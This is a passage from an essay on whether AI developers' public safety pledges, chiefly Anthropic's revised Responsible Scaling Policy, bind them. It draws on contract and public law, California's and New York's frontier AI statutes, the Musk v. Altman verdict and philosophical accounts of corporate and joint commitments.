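English law gives people more room to go back on an assurance. The leading case is *Central London Property Trust Limited v High Trees House Limited*, decided by the King's Bench Division in 1947. In 1937 a company leased a block of flats to its subsidiary for £2,500 a year. The war left London short of tenants, so the landlord agreed to halve the rent. By early 1945 the flats were full, and that September the landlord asked for the full rent again. It sued for the £625 difference for the last two quarters of the year, in a friendly action to test the law.

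The judge, Alfred Denning, held that the reduction had bound the landlord even if the tenant gave nothing in return, because the landlord meant the tenant to act on it and the tenant did. But both sides had understood the reduction as temporary, to last while flats stood empty, so it ended when the flats filled up, and the landlord won its £625. Anthropic can't easily argue that its own duty lapsed because circumstances changed, since AI companies were already competing when it made its pledge.

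A promisor can often end a promise by giving notice, even when changed conditions don't end it. *Promises in Equity* (2000), a lecture on these doctrines, explains that a creditor who has let a debtor off must usually give notice before returning to his original position. The law protects the debtor only as far as needed to undo the extra harm he suffered by relying on the creditor. Notice also applies only to the future. Under the rule in *Charles Rickards Ltd v Oppenheim* (1950), a buyer who has let a late seller carry on can set a new deadline by giving reasonable notice, but he can't then treat the earlier delay as a breach.

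These rules resemble Scanlon's loss-prevention principle, under which a timely warning may be enough. They give the promisee much less control than Owens's or Shiffrin's account does. By analogy, Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 might have been adequate notice for readers who could still change their plans, but not for the researcher, who had already resigned.

She would also have trouble in an English court, where promissory estoppel is only a defence. A debtor can use it to resist a creditor's claim but can't sue on the promise, and Anthropic isn't claiming anything from her. Australian judges have gone further. In *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), a retailer negotiating a lease had assured a property owner that exchanging contracts was a formality, and he began demolishing and rebuilding his premises to suit the retailer. When the retailer tried to withdraw, the High Court of Australia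 held it to its implied promise, and the owner received damages. *Promises in Equity* defends the result but argues that someone in his position should recover only what he lost by relying on the promise, because he never had a contract.

### Public bodies and legitimate expectations

Public bodies in England face a stricter rule when they withdraw a promise. In 1993 Pamela Coughlan, who had been severely disabled in a road accident, agreed to move with seven other patients from a hospital to a new home, Mardon House. The health authority promised them a "home for life". Five years later it decided to close Mardon House, citing financial reasons. According to CASCAIDr's *Legitimate expectation* (2017), the authority argued that it had legal and moral obligations to the wider community, and that preferring the good of the many was not irrational. Anthropic's argument about competition has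 the same form.

The Court of Appeal ruled for Coughlan in 1999. Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* records that the judges were willing to accept a change of policy and to pay close attention to the authority's assessment. But they found that the authority had weighed the competing interests badly, that no "overriding public interest" justified moving her, and that breaking the promise was an abuse of power. They left open whether the authority could have closed the home after offering her somewhere reasonably equivalent. The court therefore treated the promise as a pro tanto duty, which the public interest could outweigh, but the judges would check whether it did.

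The promise to Coughlan was unusually specific. The court recognised that a public body changing a general policy may only have to take the old policy into account or consult the people affected. It expected that most people who could insist on the promised benefit itself would belong to a small group, and that the promise made to them would be much like a contract. By that standard, the engineer who got a founder's personal assurance would have a far stronger case than someone who read the RSP online, who might at most have expected Anthropic to consult the public before changing it.

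Neither of them could use this doctrine against Anthropic, because it governs how public bodies use their powers. *Legitimate Expectation* (2001), a note on Coughlan's case, links the ruling to the need to redress the imbalance of power between citizen and state. People who deal with a private company mostly have to rely on contracts and consumer protection law. The difference between public bodies and private companies may be less sharp morally, because people can't avoid an AI catastrophe by refusing to deal with the company that causes it, as they could avoid a shop they distrust.

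### Deception and retroactive changes

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. After seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy principles. It considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording or a minor qualification may not protect the company.

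Deception law resembles Scanlon's principles against manipulation and carelessness. It would be most relevant to what Anthropic's staff told people between 2023 and 2025 about the pause. It is less useful against version 3.0 itself, because a company that openly drops a pledge is no longer misleading people about it. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers, rather than to job applicants or officials.

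The agency has been stricter about privacy promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers that it wouldn't sell, rent or lend their personal information without their consent. It later rewrote its policy to allow sharing and applied the change to information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged that this was unfair. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out the information, and agreed not to apply such changes to old data unless customers expressly consented. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of old data could also be unfair or deceptive.

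Requiring consent is close to the view that only the promisee can release the promiser. It also fits the reliance account, because notice comes too late for a customer who has handed over her data, much as it does for the researcher who has resigned. But a company can apply its old promise to old data and a new one to new data. Anthropic can't divide a pledge to pause training this way, because pausing a run for the people who read its policy in 2024 means pausing it for everyone.

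The law firm Kelley Drye wrote in 2023 that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the White House pledges. By then a press leak had revealed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, but an investigation does not establish that a company has broken the law.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California and New York have passed laws specifically on published safety frameworks. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

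New York's governor signed an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act closely tracks California's law. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for New York's starting date, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

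| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| After a material change | New text and justification within 30 days | The same |
| What the framework must describe | How the company approaches ten topics | "In detail", how it handles the same ten |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
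| Who can sue for the penalty | Only the state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General |

Neither law requires a company to give advance notice of a change, consult anyone or get outside approval. A company may weaken its framework today and tell the public in four weeks. It must publish a justification, but the laws don't specify how good the justification has to be. The framework must still cover all ten topics, including danger thresholds and safeguards. But the company chooses the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one, so it can replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing".

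A large developer may not legally leave a pledge in its framework and ignore it. Both states can fine it for failing to follow its own framework, or for making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless those statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This matches the reading of the RSP's revision clause that Anthropic promised only to follow whatever text was in force.

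Version 3.0 of the RSP appeared about eight weeks after California's law took effect. Anthropic easily met the law's deadline, because it published the new version, with reasons, on the day that version took effect. But Anthropic also publishes a separate compliance framework for the California law, so the rule on changes may not cover the RSP. If it does, Anthropic may not have justified every material change, since Zhu found that it had left many significant ones unmentioned.

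Both laws fit the view that the duty protects a shared practice of trust. They help the public trust published frameworks, but they don't compensate anyone who relied on one. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations. The researcher could still try promissory estoppel, because both laws add to a company's existing legal duties rather than replacing them.

### Musk v. Altman

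The best-known lawsuit over an AI company's founding commitments ended without a ruling on them. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company and his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had abandoned its mission in breach of a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that commits property to a charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for up to $150 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to the for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions to his donations and had supported creating a for-profit arm.

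On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year time limit, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and complained of "a precedent to loot charities". The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

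On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The case therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI's founding commitments bound it. Even a ruling on that question might have had little bearing on safety pledges. A charitable trust commits property to a purpose rather than to one person, but Musk's claim still depended on money he had given. People who only read about OpenAI's mission and admired it had given the company nothing to hold in trust.

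### Duties that courts don't enforce

Time limits on lawsuits exist partly because memories fade and evidence disappears, not because old wrongs stop being wrongs. If a man borrows $500 from a friend and avoids her until the limit has passed, she can no longer make him pay, but he still owes her the money. American contract law partly recognises this. If he later promises to repay the old debt, a court can enforce the new promise even though she gives him nothing in return.

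Conversely, a company that published its justification one day after the 30-day deadline would break California's law but might not have wronged anyone.

Judges also refuse some claims to keep the law predictable, or because they can't reliably find out what people said. The Alabama widow lost because the court saw no exchange, but few people would say her brother-in-law treated her fairly. The researcher might lose because she has no record of what a recruiter told her three years ago. That would be a good reason for a court to reject her claim, but a poor one for Anthropic, which could ask the recruiter.

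## Who carries the duty: the organisation, its leaders and people who leave

Suppose Anthropic asks the recruiter, and she remembers telling the researcher that the company would pause. The recruiter then takes a job elsewhere. The researcher may still have a claim against Anthropic, its leaders or the recruiter, or she may have no claim at all.

### Whether a company can owe anything

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) contrasts an organisation with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child. The strangers act together, but nothing about the group determines what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company, however, has goals and procedures for pursuing them in situations nobody foresaw.

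A sceptic could reply that "the company decided" is just a short way of saying what its members decided. Pettit's answer is that a group sometimes can't simply add up its members' views. Suppose a policy requires a pause if a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and three directors vote as follows:

| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we pause? |
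|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | No | No |
| Bruno | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Before the company can act sensibly, the board has to notice the conflict and overturn one of its votes. The company may then hold a view that most of its directors voted against.

*Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith, 2015) argues that a group that has procedures for making decisions can have moral duties, because its members can design those procedures to take moral reasons into account. Such a group can also make promises. It does this by deciding to commit itself and giving someone the job of announcing the commitment, which she then does because it is her job. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) fits this description, since the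 company adopted it through its own procedures and published it in its own name.

Sceptics think that only individuals have moral duties. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that basing a company's social responsibilities on ethics is a mistake that hides a confusion. Some economists and lawyers treat a company as just a web of contracts between employees, suppliers, customers and others. Sceptics also worry that blaming a company lets the guilty individuals hide behind it. Collins's *Organizations as Wrongdoers* describes an Australian inquiry which found that the country's biggest banks had charged fees to dead customers. It would be a poor result if blaming the banks meant that no banker had to answer for those fees.

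A company can have a duty without replacing the duties of its members, and some promises are hard to explain unless the company itself has one. Suppose a woman buys a £50 voucher from a bookshop, and the owner sells the business before she uses it. The new owner should accept the voucher, although he promised her nothing. Someone who doubts that companies have duties can say that he agreed to honour old vouchers when he bought the shop. But he would have had little reason to agree unless the shop itself owed the debt, rather than the previous owner.

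Collins thinks an agent can be blamed only if it can recognise its own wrongdoing, and she argues that an organisation literally feels guilt when its members feel guilty in their roles. This is hard to believe, but an organisation can owe something without feeling guilt, as the bookshop owes the woman £50.

Companies also benefit when people treat them as able to promise. Doty and Kouchak observe in *Commitments, Disrupted* that businesses often make commitments in their own name, as if they were moral actors, to obtain resources or cooperation. This doesn't prove that a business is a moral agent, but a company that has recruited people by promising in its own name is badly placed to tell them later that only individuals can promise.

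### When the leaders change

If the promise belongs to the company, a change of leaders doesn't end it. Collins and Lawford-Smith compare an organisation to a person, who remains the same person while her opinions and most of her cells change. An organisation can likewise replace all its members over time and remain the same organisation, provided it doesn't replace them all at once. When new managers overturn an old decision, the organisation has changed its mind, but it is still the organisation that made the promise.

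Mergers are harder, and Collins and Lawford-Smith leave open whether duties pass to the merged organisation. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, merged with another of Google's research teams in 2023. The merged organisation kept DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and went on doing much the same work, so it would be odd if the merger had cancelled DeepMind's promises. If mergers cancelled promises, any company could escape an inconvenient promise by merging with a willing partner.

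Anthropic can't use a change of leadership as an excuse, because Dario Amodei was its chief executive both when it published the pause pledge and when it dropped it. Mowshowitz notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. But Karnofsky had helped to devise such policies, and he began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year after it was published.

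Karnofsky did nothing wrong merely by arguing that Anthropic should drop the pledge. But because he led the work on the new version, he also had to consider what the company owed to people who had relied on the old one. His position is a little like that of a finance manager who joins a firm with a large debt. She doesn't owe the money personally, and she may advise the firm to renegotiate, or even to default if repaying would ruin it. But she can't tell the lender that the debt has nothing to do with her, because managing it is now her job.

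Karnofsky always expected large revisions, which is a fair defence of his own consistency but doesn't settle what Anthropic promised. On Pettit's account, an authorised spokesperson's words make a view the group's own, whereas a journalist only reports what the group thinks. Anthropic's 2023 commitments therefore depend on what it published and authorised people to say, not on what an outside adviser privately expected.

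Pettit also explains which excuses a group gives up when it makes a pledge. A woman who says she intends to come to a party can later explain her absence by saying that she misread her own feelings or changed her mind. A group can't plausibly say that it misread its own mind, because its official statement settled what it intended. If it pledges to act, it can't use a change of mind as an excuse either. Pettit is describing how a speaker makes it more damaging to go back on her words, not a moral duty, and Anthropic kept part of this excuse through its revision clause. But if a pledge stops a group from using a change of mind as an excuse, it also stops the group from using the different views of new managers as one.

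### Authors and people who gave assurances

The people who wrote the RSP had a duty to draft it carefully, but they didn't each owe the public a pause, just as a lawyer who drafts a contract doesn't personally owe what her client promises in it. Collins argues in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* that people who set up an organisation can fail in their duties if they leave out checks against negligence or recruit too few people to do what the organisation owes. She adds that nobody can expect founders to prepare for everything. But competition between AI companies was no surprise, so the RSP's writers could have stated from the start what Anthropic would do if its rivals didn't stop.

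The people who wrote the pledge are also among the few who know what the company meant by it. If others misunderstand it, the writers should correct them, especially if the misunderstanding helps the company recruit.

Someone who personally told a candidate that the pledge was binding may owe more. A recruiter can't stop a training run, so she can't personally promise that Anthropic will pause, but she can promise to argue against dropping the pledge, to warn the candidate if it is in danger, or to resign if the company abandons it. If she said "I'll make sure you hear first", she owes the candidate that warning herself, in addition to whatever the company owes.

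An employee who sincerely described the policy as firm, without promising anything, still has to correct what she said once she learns it is wrong. A hotel clerk who tells a guest that the last train leaves at eleven should call his room if she learns it leaves at ten, even though she doesn't run the railway. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the philosopher Robert Long suggests that someone who called the RSP a commitment should have fought the change, or should now admit that "we decided to break our commitment".

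Oliver Habryka says that the employees who assured him the policy was binding had also drafted it, and almost certainly helped decide to change it. If so, they can't say that the company misled them too. He doesn't name them, and his account is partly inference, but an employee who did all three would owe a fuller explanation than one who repeated what her manager had told her.

### Staff who only worked there, and staff who objected

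Most employees did not write the pledge or assure anyone about it, but Collins argues that they may still have duties. When an organisation has a duty, each member should use her role, as appropriate, to get the organisation to assign the necessary work, and should then do her share. Often she need only check that she has nothing to do. But if a university ought to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, a lecturer has some duty to press for the sale, even though her contract doesn't cover investments.

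These duties don't require members to work against their roles. Collins imagines that the lecturer could persuade a rival university to sell its shares by promising to teach badly at her own. Even if she ought to do that, she wouldn't be doing it as a member of her university. Similarly, an Anthropic engineer could owe people who relied on the pledge a duty to raise their case at a meeting, but her job gives her no duty to sabotage a training run.

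Collins argues in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?* that members of an organisation that has done wrong should disavow the wrong, even if they can't undo it, because what they do as part of their jobs is partly what the organisation does. If an employee's role allows her to object and she stays silent, the organisation fails, to that extent, to disavow its own conduct. An employee whose role doesn't allow her to object is excused unless she is involved in another way. The duty is also weaker the more a member would lose by objecting, or if the original wrong was minor.

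Collins applies this mainly to citizens, who can criticise their government as citizens. It fits employees less well, because few companies make public criticism part of anyone's job. It also does little for the researcher who left her university, since a stranger's disapproval won't get her post back. An employee who persuaded Anthropic to fund her search for a new post would help her more. If the company was right to drop the pledge, staff have no reason to disavow that decision, though they might still disavow careless assurances about the pledge.

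In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees had asked the company to refuse, including over 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind scientist, wrote publicly that he was ashamed to hold his job. People like him have done much of what their positions allow, and it would be unfair to blame them as if they had approved the deal. But an objector who had assured a recruit that Google would never sign such a deal would still owe that recruit an honest account of what had changed.

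Staff may have to help put things right even if they did nothing wrong. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins argues that members should share the costs of repair according to their involvement, but that uninvolved members may also owe something if they benefited from the wrong or are well placed to repair the damage. Collins says similarly in *Beyond Individualism* that citizens of rich states have duties to help right their states' past wrongs. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2026 has nothing to apologise for, but if her job includes hiring, she may be able to help someone misled by an earlier assurance.

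### People who signed in their own name

Some pledges bind individuals more directly. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced that over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included DeepMind, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, they said they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.

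In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at DeepMind, accuses the company of abandoning that commitment. He points out that Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post announcing Google's new AI principles, which no longer excluded weapons, and then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles".

The 2026 contract makes the conflict sharper. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that it allows the system to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says the intended-use wording has no legal force. Google says it remains committed to the principle that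 AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without such oversight.

None of this proves that Google's models have guided an autonomous weapon, and outsiders probably couldn't find out because the work is classified. But the signatories also promised not to *support* such weapons. A shopkeeper who has sworn never to help teenagers get alcohol has stopped taking that oath seriously if he lends his keys to a man who won't say whom he serves, even though he hasn't sold teenagers any himself. The evidence against Musk is thinner. His company xAI also has a classified Pentagon contract, but The Decoder doesn't give any of its terms on weapons.

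Hassabis signed the 2018 pledge as an individual, so Google's new principles couldn't change it. Turner quotes him as saying that Google bought DeepMind on terms that ruled out military use of its technology. If Google promised that to DeepMind's founders, they could release Google from it, and Hassabis arguably gave his own consent by helping to announce the new principles. He couldn't release himself from the 2018 pledge in the same way. If he still holds to it, he should explain how the contract is compatible with it. If he doesn't, he should say so and ask the institute to remove his name, because people may still be relying on his signature.

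Hassabis's personal pledge required him to use his influence at Google, but it can't have required him to stop the contract whatever the consequences, because he doesn't control the company. Turner says he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for stricter contract terms and oversight, and that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. This is one participant's account, and Hassabis may have done more in private. But a chief executive who signed in his own name should do more than forward a proposal, and should be more willing to resign than a junior engineer who never signed.

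### After resignation

Turner resigned after Google signed the contract. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, had complained in April that managers were asking staff to trust the leadership. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she too has since left over the company's military contracts.

People who resign lose the duties that depended on their role. On Collins's account, a member's duty is to use her position, so the duty ends when she gives up the position. In Liberman's example, a politician is no longer bound by her oath to uphold the constitution once she leaves office. A former Anthropic employee therefore doesn't have to keep pressing the company to honour its old pledge merely because she once worked there.

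A leader who leaves still has some duty to keep the promises she made personally. If a letting agent tells a tenant "I'll see that the boiler is fixed before your baby arrives" and changes jobs a week later, he can no longer order the repair. He should still ring his old office, and tell the tenant if nobody there will take it on. The landlord remains responsible for the repair throughout.

Resigning can keep a promise or break it, depending on what the person promised. If someone who signed the weapons pledge is assigned to work on an autonomous weapon and can't refuse, she may have to leave, because staying would mean taking part. A manager who promised recruits he would vote against dropping a safety pledge breaks that promise if he resigns the day before the vote to avoid a quarrel. Turner thought Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had enormous leverage because his departure would be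 a disaster for the company. If someone in that position has reassured people, threatening to leave may do more for them than leaving quietly.

The recruiter who has moved to another company can no longer argue for a pause at Anthropic or pay the researcher from Anthropic's funds. But she can confirm in writing what she told the researcher, and she owes the researcher that confirmation if the researcher needs it to ask Anthropic for help.

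## Whether shared membership strengthens the duty

The researcher and the recruiter were colleagues for two years, and many people think colleagues owe each other more than strangers do. If they are right, the researcher may have a stronger claim on Anthropic than an outsider who gave up just as much because of the pause pledge.

Three kinds of tie might strengthen a developer's duty to people who relied on its pledge. Employees belong to the organisation that made the pledge. Rival firms may have signed the same pledge, although they compete with the developer in almost everything else. Outside evaluators work with the developer by agreement, sometimes inside its lab, but are not part of it.

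### Duties that come with membership

Associative duties are duties people have because they share a relationship or a membership. In *Families, Nations and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) observes that most people recognise such duties to relatives and friends, and many recognise them to colleagues, fellow union members or members of the same club. He thinks people may see almost any group as creating duties if belonging to it matters to them. People who disapprove of a group, such as a gang, tend to deny that its members owe each other loyalty. Scheffler describes these beliefs without deciding whether the duties are genuine.

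Associative duties are usually thought to be stronger than duties to strangers. A man may have to drive all night to help his brother, but only a few miles out of his way to help a stranger. If both need him at once, he may have to help his brother first, even if the stranger's need is somewhat greater. If Anthropic had duties like this to its employees, it would have to accept a greater burden to put things right for them than for outsiders, and to help them first.

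Ronald Dworkin's account is more demanding. *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations* quotes his definition of associative obligations as "the special responsibilities social practice attaches to membership" in a group such as a family or a neighbourhood. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he required that social practice recognise the group as one that can have such duties. Its members must also regard the duties as special to the group, as owed to each other personally rather than to the group as a whole, and as arising from a general concern for one another. Dworkin added that this concern must be equal for all members.

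A small team of engineers might meet these conditions, but a large company probably doesn't. An employee's duties at work are mostly to her employer rather than to her colleagues, and companies rarely set pay out of equal concern for everyone. Rival firms don't meet the conditions either, since nobody expects OpenAI to look after Google's welfare. Evaluators shouldn't try to meet them, because a tester who felt bound to protect a developer's interests would be bad at the job. Dworkin's account might therefore explain why the recruiter should help her former colleague, but it gives the researcher little extra claim on the company.

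### Unchosen duties and unfair advantages

Scheffler discusses two objections to associative duties. The voluntarist objection is that nobody should acquire duties just by being in a group, without doing something to take them on, such as joining the group or accepting its benefits. This objection is hard to accept for siblings, who never chose each other. *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* draws a reply from Scheffler's later work and from the philosopher Michael Hardimon. A good life includes close relationships as well as freedom from burdens. If those relationships can't exist without unchosen duties, the loss of freedom may be worth it.

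The objection is weaker in a workplace, because employees apply for their jobs and companies choose whom to hire. But this also means that shared membership explains less of what they owe each other. If Anthropic owes an employee something because of what it agreed to when it hired her, the duty comes from the agreement rather than from shared membership.

The distributive objection is that associative duties are unfair to outsiders. Scheffler imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no special ties. A and B then join a group whose members must put each other first. C now has a weaker claim on each of them than they have on each other, though he still owes them as much as before. A and B get this priority on top of the pleasure of belonging to the group. The unfairness is worse if they are richer than C.

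One reply is that people can't have rewarding relationships unless they are allowed to commit to putting each other first. Scheffler points out that this explains why members want such commitments, but that outsiders' interests still have to count in deciding which ones are permissible. *Associative Political Obligations and the Distributive Objection* (2015) argues that political duties to fellow members often needn't disadvantage outsiders very seriously. The same is true of some things a company might do for its staff. If Anthropic paid six months' severance to an employee whom a recruiter had misled, the public would lose almost nothing, but keeping a dangerous model on sale to protect the value of employees' shares could do the public great harm.

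### A new duty or a weightier one

Shared membership might create a duty to people who relied on a pledge, or it might only strengthen a duty they were already owed. Riedener and Schwind favour the second view for personal relationships. Anyone has some reason to help Lea move house, because it would spare her a sore back, and her friend Colin has a stronger reason than a stranger does. But if something would do Lea no good, their friendship gives Colin no reason to do it.

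On this view, working at Anthropic does not by itself give an employee a claim to compensation if she paid no attention to the pause pledge. An employee who did rely on it might have a stronger claim than an outsider who relied on it equally. This is hard to judge because employees usually differ from outsiders in other ways too.

Suppose a choir announces a tour to Vienna and then cancels it, after a singer and a fan have each spent £300 on a nonrefundable hotel room. If the choir can repay only one of them, it isn't obvious that it should choose the singer. If she has also spent a year of evenings learning the music, she has lost more than the fan, but her stronger claim comes from that work. Similarly, an academic who spent two years designing tests for a pause at Anthropic's request, without joining the company, would seem to have much the same claim as the researcher.

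Membership may still create some duties of its own. *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* proposes a test for such duties. The relationship must be valuable for its own sake, and it must be true that, in the world as it is, the relationship couldn't exist unless people recognised the duty. A duty to pause fails this test, since people can be good colleagues at a company that never pauses training. A duty among colleagues to be honest about the dangers of their work is more likely to pass, at least within a close team. If it does, the recruiter owed the researcher honesty as a colleague, in addition to what she owed for giving her an assurance.

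### How a joint commitment works

Rival firms have no workplace in common, but they may have committed themselves together. Margaret Gilbert has spent decades developing a theory of such commitments. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, uses the example of two people, Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. On her account, they become jointly committed as follows:

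1. Each openly shows that he or she is ready to be committed with the other to getting to the bank. "Shall we walk to the bank?" and "Yes, let's" would be enough.
2. Both know that both have done this, and neither is in any doubt that the other knows it.
3. They now have one commitment between them, to pursue the goal "as a body", which means acting together as a single person with that goal would.
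4. Each therefore has a commitment to do his or her part. These individual commitments depend on the joint one and last only as long as it does.

José can't end the commitment by announcing that he is going home. Gilbert (2015) explains this in *Joint Commitment* by comparing it with a personal decision. If Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, she can change her mind, because she made the decision alone. Marta and José made their commitment together, so both of them have to agree to end it.

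If José stops halfway, Marta can demand that he keep walking and rebuke him if he doesn't. A passer-by could point out that the bank is further on, but has no standing to do either. According to Gilbert, this is because Marta is a co-author of the commitment, so she is demanding something that is in a sense hers.

This standing is limited. Marta may have the right to rebuke José even when it would be kinder to ask if he feels ill. José may also be justified in stopping without her agreement, for example to help someone who has collapsed. Gilbert doesn't consider these obligations moral, so she thinks even a wicked plan can create them.

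People can also agree on easier terms for leaving. Gilbert describes Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both. When Patty says she is stopping, Fred has no complaint, because they both understood that either could stop at any time. A company that joins a pledge on that understanding can also leave at any time.

### Mutual reliance as an alternative

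Facundo Alonso, another philosopher of shared action, thinks that mutual reliance explains much of what Gilbert attributes to joint commitment. When people intend to do something together, each normally relies on the others to do their parts and knows that they are relying on him. By openly encouraging this reliance, each normally comes to owe it to the others not to let them down. This duty rests on ordinary moral principles about reliance, like Scanlon's and MacCormick's, so Alonso doesn't need a special kind of commitment to explain it.

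Gilbert replies to accounts of this type that people who make an agreement usually come to rely on each other, but that this reliance is a likely result of the agreement rather than part of it. She thinks each party has a right to demand that the others keep the agreement simply because they made it. She also doubts that a moral requirement to meet someone's expectations would give that person the standing to demand that they be met.

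Suppose two neighbours agree to clear snow from their shared drive at eight in the morning, but each privately doubts the other and pays a teenager to come at nine as a backup. If one stays in bed, the other can still say, "We agreed to do this." Gilbert's theory explains this complaint better than Alonso's does. The complaint would be much more serious if the neighbour who was let down had turned down the last available snowplough because of the agreement, and Alonso's theory explains why. In a dispute between companies, we can therefore use Gilbert's account to help settle who may object and Alonso's to help settle how much the withdrawing company has to put right.

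### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. The companies added that their approaches might evolve and that they would publicly explain any changes.

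Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the undertaking not to develop such a model, because Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach. Whether the other signatories could object depends partly on whether the sixteen companies made one joint commitment or sixteen separate ones.

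The developers agreed to the same text at the same time, and each knew that the others had. This is some evidence of a joint commitment. Gilbert's theory doesn't require the parties to know each other personally.

However, people can make identical pledges without making an agreement. *Two Theories of Agreement* (2007) explains why it is difficult to build an agreement out of separate undertakings. Suppose two neighbours each vow at a party to stop burning garden rubbish. If both vows are unconditional, the neighbours have two vows but no agreement. If each says "I'll stop if you stop", both can keep their word while still burning rubbish. If one vows unconditionally and the other conditionally, the first has to stop even if the second doesn't, so their commitments don't depend on each other as they would in an agreement. Gilbert also denies that an agreement is simply an exchange of promises.

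None of the Seoul companies made its pledge conditional on what the others did. Each was to write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, and the text included no procedure for the companies to hold one another to account. Their pledges about how to handle dangerous models are therefore better read as parallel than as joint. The companies may also have made a modest joint commitment to publish frameworks by the Paris summit.

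The answer affects what a company that withdraws would owe the others, and whether they would still have to keep their own pledges:

| How to understand the pledge | What a company that withdraws owes the others | Whether the others are still bound |
|---|---|---|
| One joint commitment | It must seek their agreement first, and they may rebuke it if it doesn't | Yes, until they end the commitment together |
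| Parallel pledges | Nothing as fellow signatories, beyond what it promised everyone | Yes, because no pledge depended on another |
| Mutual reliance | Warning, and perhaps compensation, if they accepted costs because they expected it to do the same | Less strongly, if they joined mainly for the sake of mutual restraint |

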